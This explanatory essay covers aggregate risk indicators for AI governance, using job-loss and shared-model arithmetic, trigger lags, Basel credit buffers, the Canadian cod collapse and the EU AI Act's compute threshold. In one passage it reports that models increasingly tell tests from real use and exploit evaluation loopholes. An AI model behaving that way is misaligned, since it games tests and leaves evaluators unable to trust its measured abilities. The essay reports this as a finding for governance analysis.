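# Aggregate indicators and feedback mechanisms in AI governance

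## Why testing each model does not limit the total risk

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with one product at a time. A company trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and releases it. This testing, usually done before release, is called model-level evaluation.

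Some harms depend on how much AI is in use at once, however good each model is. Widespread job loss is the clearest example. To act on such harms, a government needs an aggregate indicator, which is a number that describes many deployments, firms or people together, such as the total users of a service or the share of jobs lost in a sector. Other fields of policy use such numbers. Central banks respond to the inflation rate, and fisheries ministries set catch limits from estimates of the whole fish stock. It is still an open question whether rules for AI can work the same way and correct a change before it becomes permanent.

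### The model, the deployed system and the population

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) compares a conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants with a language-model "copilot" that assists a bank's underwriters. In the copilot's case, the model is the trained network alone, which its developer can test in a laboratory. The deployed system is that model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards, users and surroundings, which here include the underwriters who rely on the copilot, their supervisors and their paperwork. The population is every deployment at every lender.

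Some risks can be found by testing a model, others by observing the deployed system, and others only by looking across the population of deployed systems. A copilot can pass every accuracy test while the underwriters using it gradually stop checking its suggestions, which is a problem with the deployed system. If most lenders in a country buy the same copilot and begin to refuse the same applicants, no lender could find that pattern in its own records.

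Simons and Broniatowski had a language model play four bank roles and apply a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to hard cases. In the 120 scored answers, the framework fitted the conventional model better than the copilot, whose risk came partly from work habits. Because the staff were simulated and a language model scored the answers, the result is better evidence about the framework's wording than about banks.

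The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, as a legal label for certain individual models.) The report classes effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy as systemic. Both concern society as a whole, so neither could appear in one model's test results. Developers can also miss a single model's dangerous abilities before release because, according to the report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

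### What company safety frameworks measure

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, describe their testing in documents called safety frameworks. These usually consist of if-then commitments. The company picks a few dangers, typically loss of control over the AI itself and the AI's help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. For each danger, it defines a worrying level of ability and tests new models against it. If a model reaches that level, the company must apply matching safeguards, and if it cannot, it should stop developing or releasing the model.

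*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

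The most important scores for estimating total risk are those on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. Of the twelve companies, Meta scored highest on defining one, with 22%. Some name a severity. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability that the company would accept. The twelve companies provide no figures that could be added up to find the total risk they permit themselves. Ten of them also scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside their models, such as the growing skill of attackers.

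Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written promises and took them at face value, so a company with careful practices but little documentation scores badly. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. The version of Anthropic's policy they scored has since been replaced.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, states that the overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.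 The policy therefore now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

The rewrite introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. The reports are due every three to six months and get outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high.

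*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow. It leaves open whether the change will do good on balance. That seems fair. Even if Anthropic had fully kept its old promise, the promise covered only one company's share of the risk.

A company can meet a risk threshold even if its newest model, assessed alone, does not. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research, and the company can meet it by observing or expecting AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice their earlier pace, plausibly because of that automation. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it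 expected to build. In the technical report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, the company had written that this model did not meet it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, but someone who had seen only the model's assessment would have concluded that the threshold had not yet been met. At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but such a pause does not bind its competitors.

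### Two calculations

Take an imaginary country with 10 million jobs and a rule that no single deployment of AI may remove more than 0.1% of them. Five hundred deployments go ahead. Each removes 0.02% of the jobs, or 2,000, which is a fifth of what the rule allows. Together they remove

500 × 0.02% = 10%

of all jobs, which is a million, and nobody has broken the rule. (If each deployment removes 0.02% of the jobs still left when it arrives, the total is 1 − 0.9998^500, or about 9.5%. The difference hardly matters.) The sum leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, but those too would show up only in a national count.

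The total risk is the number of deployments multiplied by their average effect, and the rule limits only the effect. To keep total losses under 5%, the government would have to set the limit for each deployment at 0.01% if there were 500 deployments and at 0.005% if there were 1,000, so it would need to know the number in advance.

Nuclear regulators can multiply the risk per reactor by the number of reactors. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes how the US regulator requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. This limit also applies to single units, but for a fleet of 100 reactors it means at most about one such accident a century on average. The regulator can work this out because it licenses every reactor and so knows how many there are. Most uses of AI need no licence, so nobody has the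 count needed for the same calculation.

The other calculation concerns harms that happen at the same time. Suppose 100 firms each face a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. In the first case, every firm uses its own model and the failures are independent. In the second, all the firms rely on one shared model, so they all fail when it fails.

| | Separate models | One shared model |
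|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

An auditor who checked the firms one by one would find a 1% yearly risk at each, whether they used separate models or shared one. The firms sharing a model would look safer for a while, because in 99 years out of 100 none of them would fail. Even if only half of each firm's risk came from a common cause and the other half from its own mistakes, the chance of all 100 failing together in a given year would still be about 1 in 200.

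When many firms depend on one model, a single thorough test protects them all. A developer who cuts the model's chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% reduces the risk for 100 firms at once, which is a good reason to continue testing models. But how low that chance should be depends on how many firms rely on the model, which testing the model doesn't measure.

### Feedback loops and the cost of delay

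To control a total, somebody has to keep measuring it and responding. In a feedback loop, a measurement leads to a correction, whose effect is then measured. The loop needs an indicator, such as the share of jobs lost to AI according to quarterly statistics, and a trigger, which is a value fixed in advance at which someone must act or publicly decide whether to act. It also needs a responsible body, perhaps a labour ministry, with the power to make the correction, such as halting new deployments. Every loop has a lag, which is the time from a change in the world to the effect of the correction, including the time spent measuring and deciding.

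An indicator is part of a feedback loop only if some responsible body has the power to act on it, and that body is easy to forget. In the lending simulation, Simons and Broniatowski found that people in every role could turn the framework into tasks of their own. The difficulty afterwards was in getting warnings to someone who could make changes, and getting decisions back to the people who would carry them out.

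The lag determines how early the trigger must sit. Suppose the measured quantity doubles every D months and the lag is L months. If the quantity stands at the trigger value today, then by the time the correction bites it will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D). For it to arrive exactly at the limit and no higher,

trigger × 2^(L/D) = limit, and so trigger = limit × 2^(−L/D).

With a doubling time of six months and a lag of twelve, the quantity doubles twice while everyone is measuring and deciding. The trigger must therefore sit at 2^(−2), a quarter of the limit. A government that wants to stop job losses at 10% has to act at 2.5%, when three quarters of the permitted damage has yet to happen and many people will doubt that any more is coming. Other combinations give these triggers, as a share of the limit:

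| Doubling time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the correction stops all growth as soon as it takes effect. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of D. If officials set the trigger at a quarter of the limit because they expect the quantity to double every six months, but it actually doubles every four, it will reach twice the limit before the correction takes effect.

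Lags in AI are long compared with the speed of change. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle its uncertainty about biological risk, but reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, nearly four months after the 15 July date that its conclusions covered. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of that date was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anything that doubles every six months grows by about half in nearly four months, and that period covers only measurement, so any response would add to the delay.

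Measurement error means the trigger has to be even lower. If the reading can be as much as 20% below the true value, a true value of 25% of the limit can be measured as 20%, so the trigger has to be set at 20%. If the reading is instead 20% too high, the alarm goes off when the true value is about 17% of the limit, about three and a half months sooner than necessary.

Early triggers cause false alarms. A trend that would have levelled off by itself at a third of the limit still sets off the trigger. The government then halts useful products unnecessarily, and the officials who ordered the halt will find it harder to order the next one. Suppose that only one in five of the trends that reach the trigger would ever have reached the limit. Acting every time is then justified only if the harm avoided in that one case is more than five times the loss caused by each correction. The government can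 reduce this problem by attaching a less burdensome measure to the early trigger, such as monthly counts in place of quarterly ones, and keeping the more burdensome one for later. Shortening the lag helps more. In the six-month example, cutting it from twelve months to six moves the trigger from a quarter of the limit to half.

### Irreversible changes and gamed numbers

Going past a limit by mistake does harm, but sometimes the government can still bring the quantity back down and set the trigger lower next time. An irreversible threshold is a point after which nobody can restore the earlier state, or not within a useful time. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it cannot recall the copies. A trade whose experienced workers have left might be rebuilt, but perhaps not within ten years.

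Irreversible harm also takes away the chance to learn from mistakes. The United States passed its safety law for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, and Behrens and Özcan observe that other industries also got their risk thresholds late, often after a high-profile accident. Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that gradually made aviation and nuclear power safer. In such cases officials have to set a trigger from a forecast rather than by trial and error, and they have the most reason to tolerate false alarms.

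The other persistent danger is gaming, which means improving the measured number without improving what it was meant to represent. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The rule about 0.1% of jobs is easy to game, because a company with a deployment that would remove 0.5% can register it as ten smaller ones. Splitting a deployment would not change a national count of lost jobs, but companies could still lower that count in other ways, such as recording dismissals as early retirements.

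*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from an Oxford research programme, reports how 166 specialists rated statements in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents agreed that Goodhart's law is a problem for thresholds (1.20) and that conflicts of interest could influence how people set them (1.54). They most wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof, which in the paper means frequently updated (1.47), and enforceable by governments (1.46). They cared much less whether a threshold is a number (0.62), and they firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43).

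They also agreed that different thresholds should use different measures, and that not all of those measures should describe a model. In a public consultation alongside the survey, 14 of the 45 participants proposed thresholds for the setting in which a system operates or the number of people it reaches, and five proposed thresholds for economic impact. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and its write-up concedes that the survey may have made them look like one.

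Respondents' support for binding thresholds depended on the type of threshold. They agreed that a company should pause development and deployment when a model crosses a red line, an ability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards (1.27). They agreed less strongly on a pause when a model passes a lower capability threshold and the company cannot provide adequate safeguards (0.83). They had no strong opinion on a strict rule against deploying systems that exceed thresholds defined by the probability and severity of harm (0.00), mainly because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable.

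## Two older regimes: bank capital buffers and cod quotas

Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, bank supervisors worked much as AI evaluators do now. They checked whether each bank had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, but paid less attention to how fast lending was growing across the economy. After the crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes standards for banks worldwide, added a rule based on total lending. This rule, the countercyclical capital buffer, is part of Basel III. A proposal to regulate AI developers as a sector borrows from the Basel rules. In Canada, a cod stock collapsed even though the country had set quotas from estimates of the whole stock since the 1970s.

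### How the buffer works

Banks build up extra capital while credit is booming and use it when the boom ends. A bank that has lost money and is close to its legal minimum will cut its lending, which makes a recession worse. A bank with spare capital can absorb the loss and keep lending. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out a three-step calculation.

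The national authority, often the central bank, starts by adding up all the debt of households and non-financial companies and dividing it by GDP. Ideally the total includes debt owed to foreign banks, investment funds and bondholders as well as to domestic banks. Banks then can't lower the ratio by moving their lending to firms outside the banking system, which would be the easiest way to game it.

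The next step is to find the trend. Credit has grown faster than GDP for decades in many countries, so a high ratio isn't alarming in itself. The authority fits a smooth line to the ratio's history with a statistical tool, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the trend values μ that minimise

Σ (c_t − μ_t)² + λ Σ [(μ_{t+1} − μ_t) − (μ_t − μ_{t−1})]²

where c_t is the ratio in quarter t. The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the penalty for bending. Economists who study ordinary business cycles use 1,600. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and the usual scaling multiplies 1,600 by four to the fourth power, which gives roughly the Committee's 400,000. With so heavy a penalty, the trend takes years to follow a boom. The authority uses only the data available up to the quarter in question.

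The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus its trend, in percentage points. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) found that the gap nearly equals the change in the ratio over the previous 16 quarters. A gap of 6 therefore means, roughly, that private debt as a share of GDP has risen by 6 percentage points in four years.

The last step turns the gap into a suggested buffer, the buffer guide. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, at 10. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other holdings, with the riskier ones counting for more.) In between it rises in a straight line, so a gap of 6 gives

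2.5% × (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 1.25%.

A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital. If it falls short, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

The Committee's guidance includes British figures for the years around the crisis. The last column here applies the formula to them.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
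|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

Officials don't have to follow the buffer guide. The Basel rules use guided discretion, which ECB (2019) describes as combining buffer guides based on risk indicators with judgement about a wider range of data. Authorities must publish the guide regularly, but they may set a different buffer if they explain the decision publicly. ESRB (2014), an EU recommendation, also treats the guide as neither automatic nor binding. Bulgaria's central bank kept its buffer at 2% for the last quarter of 2026 although credit was lower than usual relative to GDP (news agency BTA, *Bulgaria's Central Bank Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate for Banks at 2%*).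 The bank had also looked at credit growth, borrowing levels and the housing market.

Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead, because banks need time to raise capital, while a reduction takes effect immediately. The notice period makes up most of the lag, and British figures give an idea of its effect. If statistics had arrived three months after each quarter and officials had followed the guide at once, giving a full year's notice, banks would have been holding a buffer of about 1.3% when the crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. That was the buffer indicated for early 2006, and by the time the crisis began the gap corresponded to 2.5%. Even 2.5% would have been too little. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites Bank of England analysis suggesting that British banks needed 3.5–5% in 2007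 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

### How well the gap predicts crises

The Basel Committee tabulated the gap for the year before each of 24 banking crises. It averaged more than 2 points before 19 of them and more than 10 before 15. The worst miss was Germany in 2007, where the gap was about −11. The Committee classes that crisis as one driven by international exposures, which a measure of borrowing inside Germany could hardly have detected. The record also looks better than it would on new data, because the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises, including these.

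A later comparison supports the choice of indicator. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) tested six indicators on 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. They scored each by the probability that it was higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen normal quarter, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. The gap was the best single indicator two to five years before a crisis, early enough for a rule that gives banks a year's notice. Closer to the crisis, the share of income spent on debt payments did better. In a wider sample, the gap did worse for emerging economies, though there were at most ten crises in those economies to test it on. Both economists work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee and whose researchers first proposed the gap, but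 they published the weak results along with the strong ones.

Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), made the most damaging criticism in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. They calculated the US credit-to-GDP gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010 twice, once with only the data up to that quarter and once with the whole series. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With the Committee's smoothing parameter, the two versions had opposite signs 27% of the time. Corrections to the credit and GDP statistics explained little of the revisions. Most of the change came from the estimated trend, because nobody can tell whether a rise at the end of a series is a boom or a lasting change until more years have passed.

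To see how this would affect policy, they supposed that regulators would act when the gap was in the top tenth of its past values. The real-time gap flagged 91% of the quarters that belonged there in hindsight, but only 40% of the quarters it flagged did belong there. They estimated that a buffer of 2 percentage points ordered on a false alarm at the end of 2001, as the United States was coming out of a recession, would have reduced lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion.

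The BIS economists reply that hindsight is the wrong standard. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that a gap calculated with later data predicts crises no better than the real-time gap, except less than a year ahead, when it is too late to raise the buffer. The revised gap may still be a better description of how unusual credit was. The two sides can also classify the same quarter differently. Edge and Meisenzahl treat the second quarter of 2003 as a false alarm, but in the Committee's table it falls in the fifth year before the American crisis of 2007, when the gap averaged more than 9 points. A regulator who raised the buffer in 2003 would have been right about the danger but would have had to defend the decision for four years before the crisis came.

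Repullo and Saurina objected in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011) that the credit-to-GDP gap tends to be high when the economy is doing badly. In a downturn, companies draw on their credit lines while GDP stalls or falls, so the ratio keeps rising. Across seven large economies from 1986 to 2009, the correlation between the gap and GDP growth averaged −0.21, and for Britain it was −0.58. Anyone who followed the guide mechanically would have demanded the maximum buffer from British banks in 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s.

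One weakness of their calculation is that they applied the smoothing parameter of 400,000 to yearly data, whereas the Committee used 1,600 for Saudi Arabia, the only country for which it had just yearly figures. Their results for single countries also depend on the data. For example, the American correlation changes from 0.30 to −0.23 with a different measure of credit. The point about downturns still holds, because the British gap was above 20 in early 2009 in the Committee's own quarterly figures.

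Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied that the buffer exists to protect banks from the financial cycle, which is longer than the business cycle, and not to manage GDP. In 53 countries, they found a correlation of only −0.08. It disappeared when they left out the quarters in which the gap was too low to call for a buffer and the two years after each crisis began, when regulators would have released it. Leaving out the post-crisis years assumes that regulators do release the buffer. Repullo and Saurina doubted they would, because a supervisor who fears bank failures will hesitate to lower requirements in a recession, and investors may take a release as a sign that things are worse than they look.

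Nobody in this dispute recommends using the gap to time the release. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that other signals, such as credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay), work better for that. Others would take the decision away from officials. Repullo and Saurina proposed scaling banks' minimum capital up and down with GDP growth, and the Cleveland Fed's *Are the New Basel III Capital Buffers Countercyclical* (2018) explores a buffer that falls automatically in recessions.

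A long boom causes a different kind of error. The trend eventually catches up with credit, so the gap closes even though the debt is still there. In Drehmann and Tsatsaronis's example, the Netherlands, the gap signalled a crisis from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. Yet in the Basel Committee's earlier table, the Dutch gap averaged 19.5 points in the year before the crisis. This is probably because the Committee counted only lending by banks and similar institutions, in which case the definition of credit determined whether there was a warning that year.

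### March 2020 and the positive neutral buffer

The release had its first big test when the Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero with immediate effect, and cancelled a rise to 2% that it had announced for December. Sweden went from 2.5% to zero within days. Where regulators had a buffer, many of them released it quickly, contrary to what Repullo and Saurina had feared. (How much this helped is hard to say, because governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were lending freely at the same time.)

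Most countries had little or nothing to release. Their credit gaps had been low or negative since the previous crisis, so they had left the buffer at zero, in line with the guide. No measure of credit could have predicted a virus, so a buffer raised only in response to such measures could not prepare banks for this kind of shock. Banks did have other capital above the legal minimum, but authorities worry that they are reluctant to use it in a crisis unless a regulator formally lowers the requirement.

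Many regulators have since adopted a positive neutral buffer, a rate above zero that applies when risks are neither high nor low. The Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had introduced one or were doing so by November 2024, with target rates from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands. The Czech Republic adopted its buffer in 2019, before the pandemic. Regulators wanted more capital that they could release in any kind of crisis. They also admitted that they might recognise a credit boom too late or underestimate it. An early start also removes much of the lag, because banks have already raised the first one or two points of capital when the gap begins to widen.

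A standing buffer probably has a small cost in every year without a crisis. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite studies whose median estimates put the loss at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of GDP for each extra percentage point of required capital, with a long-run gain from safer banks. The new approach does not always require more capital in total. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers* reports that the European authorities using it do not expect higher requirements at the peak of the cycle. The ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that countercyclical buffers had grown since the pandemic by about as much as systemic risk buffers had shrunk.

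Regulators still use the credit gap to help decide when to set buffers above the neutral rate. But after a decade of argument about how to improve the indicator, many chose to rely on it less.

### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. In 1968, mostly foreign fleets caught a record of about 800,000 tonnes, and over the next decade the stock shrank. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and set out to rebuild the stock. Each year government scientists estimated its size, and the fisheries minister set a quota meant to take a little under a fifth of it. This was a feedback loop with a cautious target, and for several years it seemed to work.

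The scientists estimated the stock from two main sources of data. A research vessel trawled at randomly chosen places each autumn, but its results varied widely from year to year. The logbooks of commercial trawlers recorded how much cod crews caught per hour of fishing, and these catch rates stayed high through the 1980s. Catch rates are a good indicator if boats fish at random, but trawler captains go where the fish are. Cod gather in dense schools, and as the stock declined the remaining fish crowded into a smaller area, where experienced crews with better sonar could still fill their nets. The catch rates therefore measured how well the fleet could find cod, and they could mislead without anyone manipulating them.

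Inshore fishers, who set traps and nets near the coast and wait for the cod to come to them, were catching less by the middle of the decade and warned that the stock was in trouble. Their catches gave better information than the trawlers' but counted for less in the official estimates.

A simple calculation shows why a moderate error was so dangerous. Suppose the cod left in the sea after each season increase by 25% before the next. A stock of 1 million tonnes can then supply 200,000 tonnes a year forever, because the 800,000 tonnes left after each catch grow back to 1 million. Now suppose the stock is really only 800,000 tonnes and the quota stays at 200,000.

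| Year | Stock before fishing (tonnes) | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 750,000 | 27% |
| 2 | 688,000 | 29% |
| 3 | 609,000 | 33% |
| 4 | 512,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 390,000 | 51% |
| 6 | 237,000 | 84% |
| 7 | 46,000 | – |

In the first year the stock falls by 6%, a drop too small to distinguish from noise in the surveys of the time. By the time the decline is obvious, the fleet is taking half of what is left. A fixed quota takes a larger share of the stock as it shrinks, so the feedback loop pushes the stock further from its target. Real cod stocks don't grow at a constant rate, and Canada did lower its quotas, but too slowly to change this pattern.

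In early 1989, scientists concluded that the cod stock was much smaller than they had believed and that the fleet had been taking at least twice the intended share. Keeping to the target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister set 235,000, because the lower figure would have closed fish plants in towns with no other employer. An independent panel under Leslie Harris, a university president, confirmed in 1990 that the fishing was far too heavy, but that year's quota was still nearly 200,000 tonnes. On 2 July 1992, after surveys had found hardly any adult cod, the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

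More than three years passed between the corrected estimate and the closure. Better surveys might have given an earlier warning, but they would not have shortened this delay. Each year's debate started from the previous year's quota, and anyone who wanted a cut had to show it was necessary. With a positive neutral buffer, protection is already in place, and officials have to decide to remove it. A fishery run that way would start from a low quota and raise it only when there was good evidence of more fish.

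In 1992 the government announced a moratorium of two years, but it lasted 32. By the mid-1990s the stock was about 99% smaller than in the 1960s, and it hardly grew for a decade even though large-scale fishing had stopped. Biologists disagree about how much unusually cold water, a shortage of capelin (the small fish that cod eat) and seals contributed to the collapse and the slow recovery, though most consider overfishing the largest cause of the collapse. The threshold was not strictly irreversible, since the cod began to return in the mid-2000s, but a plant worker who was 40 in 1992 would have been 72 when the moratorium ended.

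Growth stalled again after about 2017. In 2021 government scientists estimated the stock at about half the limit below which they consider it at risk of serious harm. In 2023 they adopted a new model, with data going back to 1954, and lowered the limit. The stock had been above the new limit since 2016. Canada ended the moratorium in June 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 for 2025, less than 5% of the 1968 catch. The new limit may well be better science, because the old one was based on a much shorter record. But the fishery reopened after scientists lowered the limit, without a matching increase in cod.

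## The EU AI Act: compute thresholds, reach and powers to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a trigger much like the one for banks, in which a company takes on legal duties when a number passes a fixed value. However, the number measures the training of a single model. Officials decide case by case under other parts of the Act, which deal with how many people use a model and how it affects society.

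Most of the Act regulates AI systems by their use, such as scoring loan applicants or sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office. These provisions come closest to an aggregate indicator with consequences:

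| Provision | What it concerns | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65), definition of systemic risk | One model's abilities, its reach and its effects on society | None | Settles which risks count |
| Article 51, classification | One model's training | 10^25 operations | The provider must notify the Commission and take on extra duties |
| Annex XIII, criteria for designation | One model, including its reach | 10,000 business users | The Commission may impose the same duties |
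| Article 55, extra duties | One model | None | The provider must test the model and reduce its risks |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | One high-risk system in use | None | The provider must collect data on its performance |
| Article 90, alerts from scientists | One model | None | The Commission may investigate |
| Article 93, orders | One model | None | The Commission may have the model fixed, restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
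| Article 112, reviews | The Act and its effects across the EU | Dates only | The Commission must report and may propose changes |

### From systemic risk to a count of operations

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. A regulator could build an aggregate indicator from the last two parts, such as the share of European firms that depend on one model. The Act provides only for a count of a single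 model's business users, which the Commission may consider when it decides whether to impose extra duties.

The Act's main number concerns the first part. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at

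6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it needs 1.08 × 10^25 and falls under the rule.

The count includes operations from the later stages of training, but not from running the model. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a service that processes a trillion tokens a day with the smaller model performs 10^25 operations every 50 days. Because these operations are not counted, the smaller model stays below the threshold however many people use it.

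A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. Companies usually know before training begins how much computation they will use, so this duty arises early. The provider may then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It can also game the rule by keeping training just below 10^25 floating-point operations.

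The Commission has to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability each year. After three years, 1.25 × 10^24 operations would produce a model as able as one that took 10^25 at the start, and the threshold would have to fall by a factor of eight to cover it. But the legal definition refers to the most advanced models, and if those use ever more computation, there is an argument for raising the threshold. The Commission would have to choose whether the threshold should follow a fixed level of ability or the most advanced models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to any amendment, and can extend this to six.

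The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model: its size, its training data, the computation used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its test results. The other two concern reach. They are the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure, and impact on the EU market, which is presumed once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

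Ten thousand businesses is a small share of the EU's more than 30 million, about one in 3,000. But a model that passes this number has met only one of seven criteria, and the Commission does not have to act. The count may also miss many relevant firms, because a company that uses a model through another company's product may never register with the model's provider.

### Risk tiers and monitoring after release

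Article 55 places four extra duties on providers of models in the systemic-risk class. They must test their models (including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack. The article does not define an acceptable level of risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, leaves that to the companies, within limits. Under the code, companies define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, and these must always include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, though a company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least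 one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

For cyberattacks, a company might place a model that helps beginners exploit known flaws in the first tier, one that finds new flaws by itself in the second, and one that can break into a well-defended network in the third. It must explain which tiers it will accept and with what safeguards. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, users can find ways to improve a model after release, and safeguards can fail. The company may therefore have to treat a model that nearly reaches the third tier as if it had reached it. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It must also forecast when it will have a model in a higher tier than any so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

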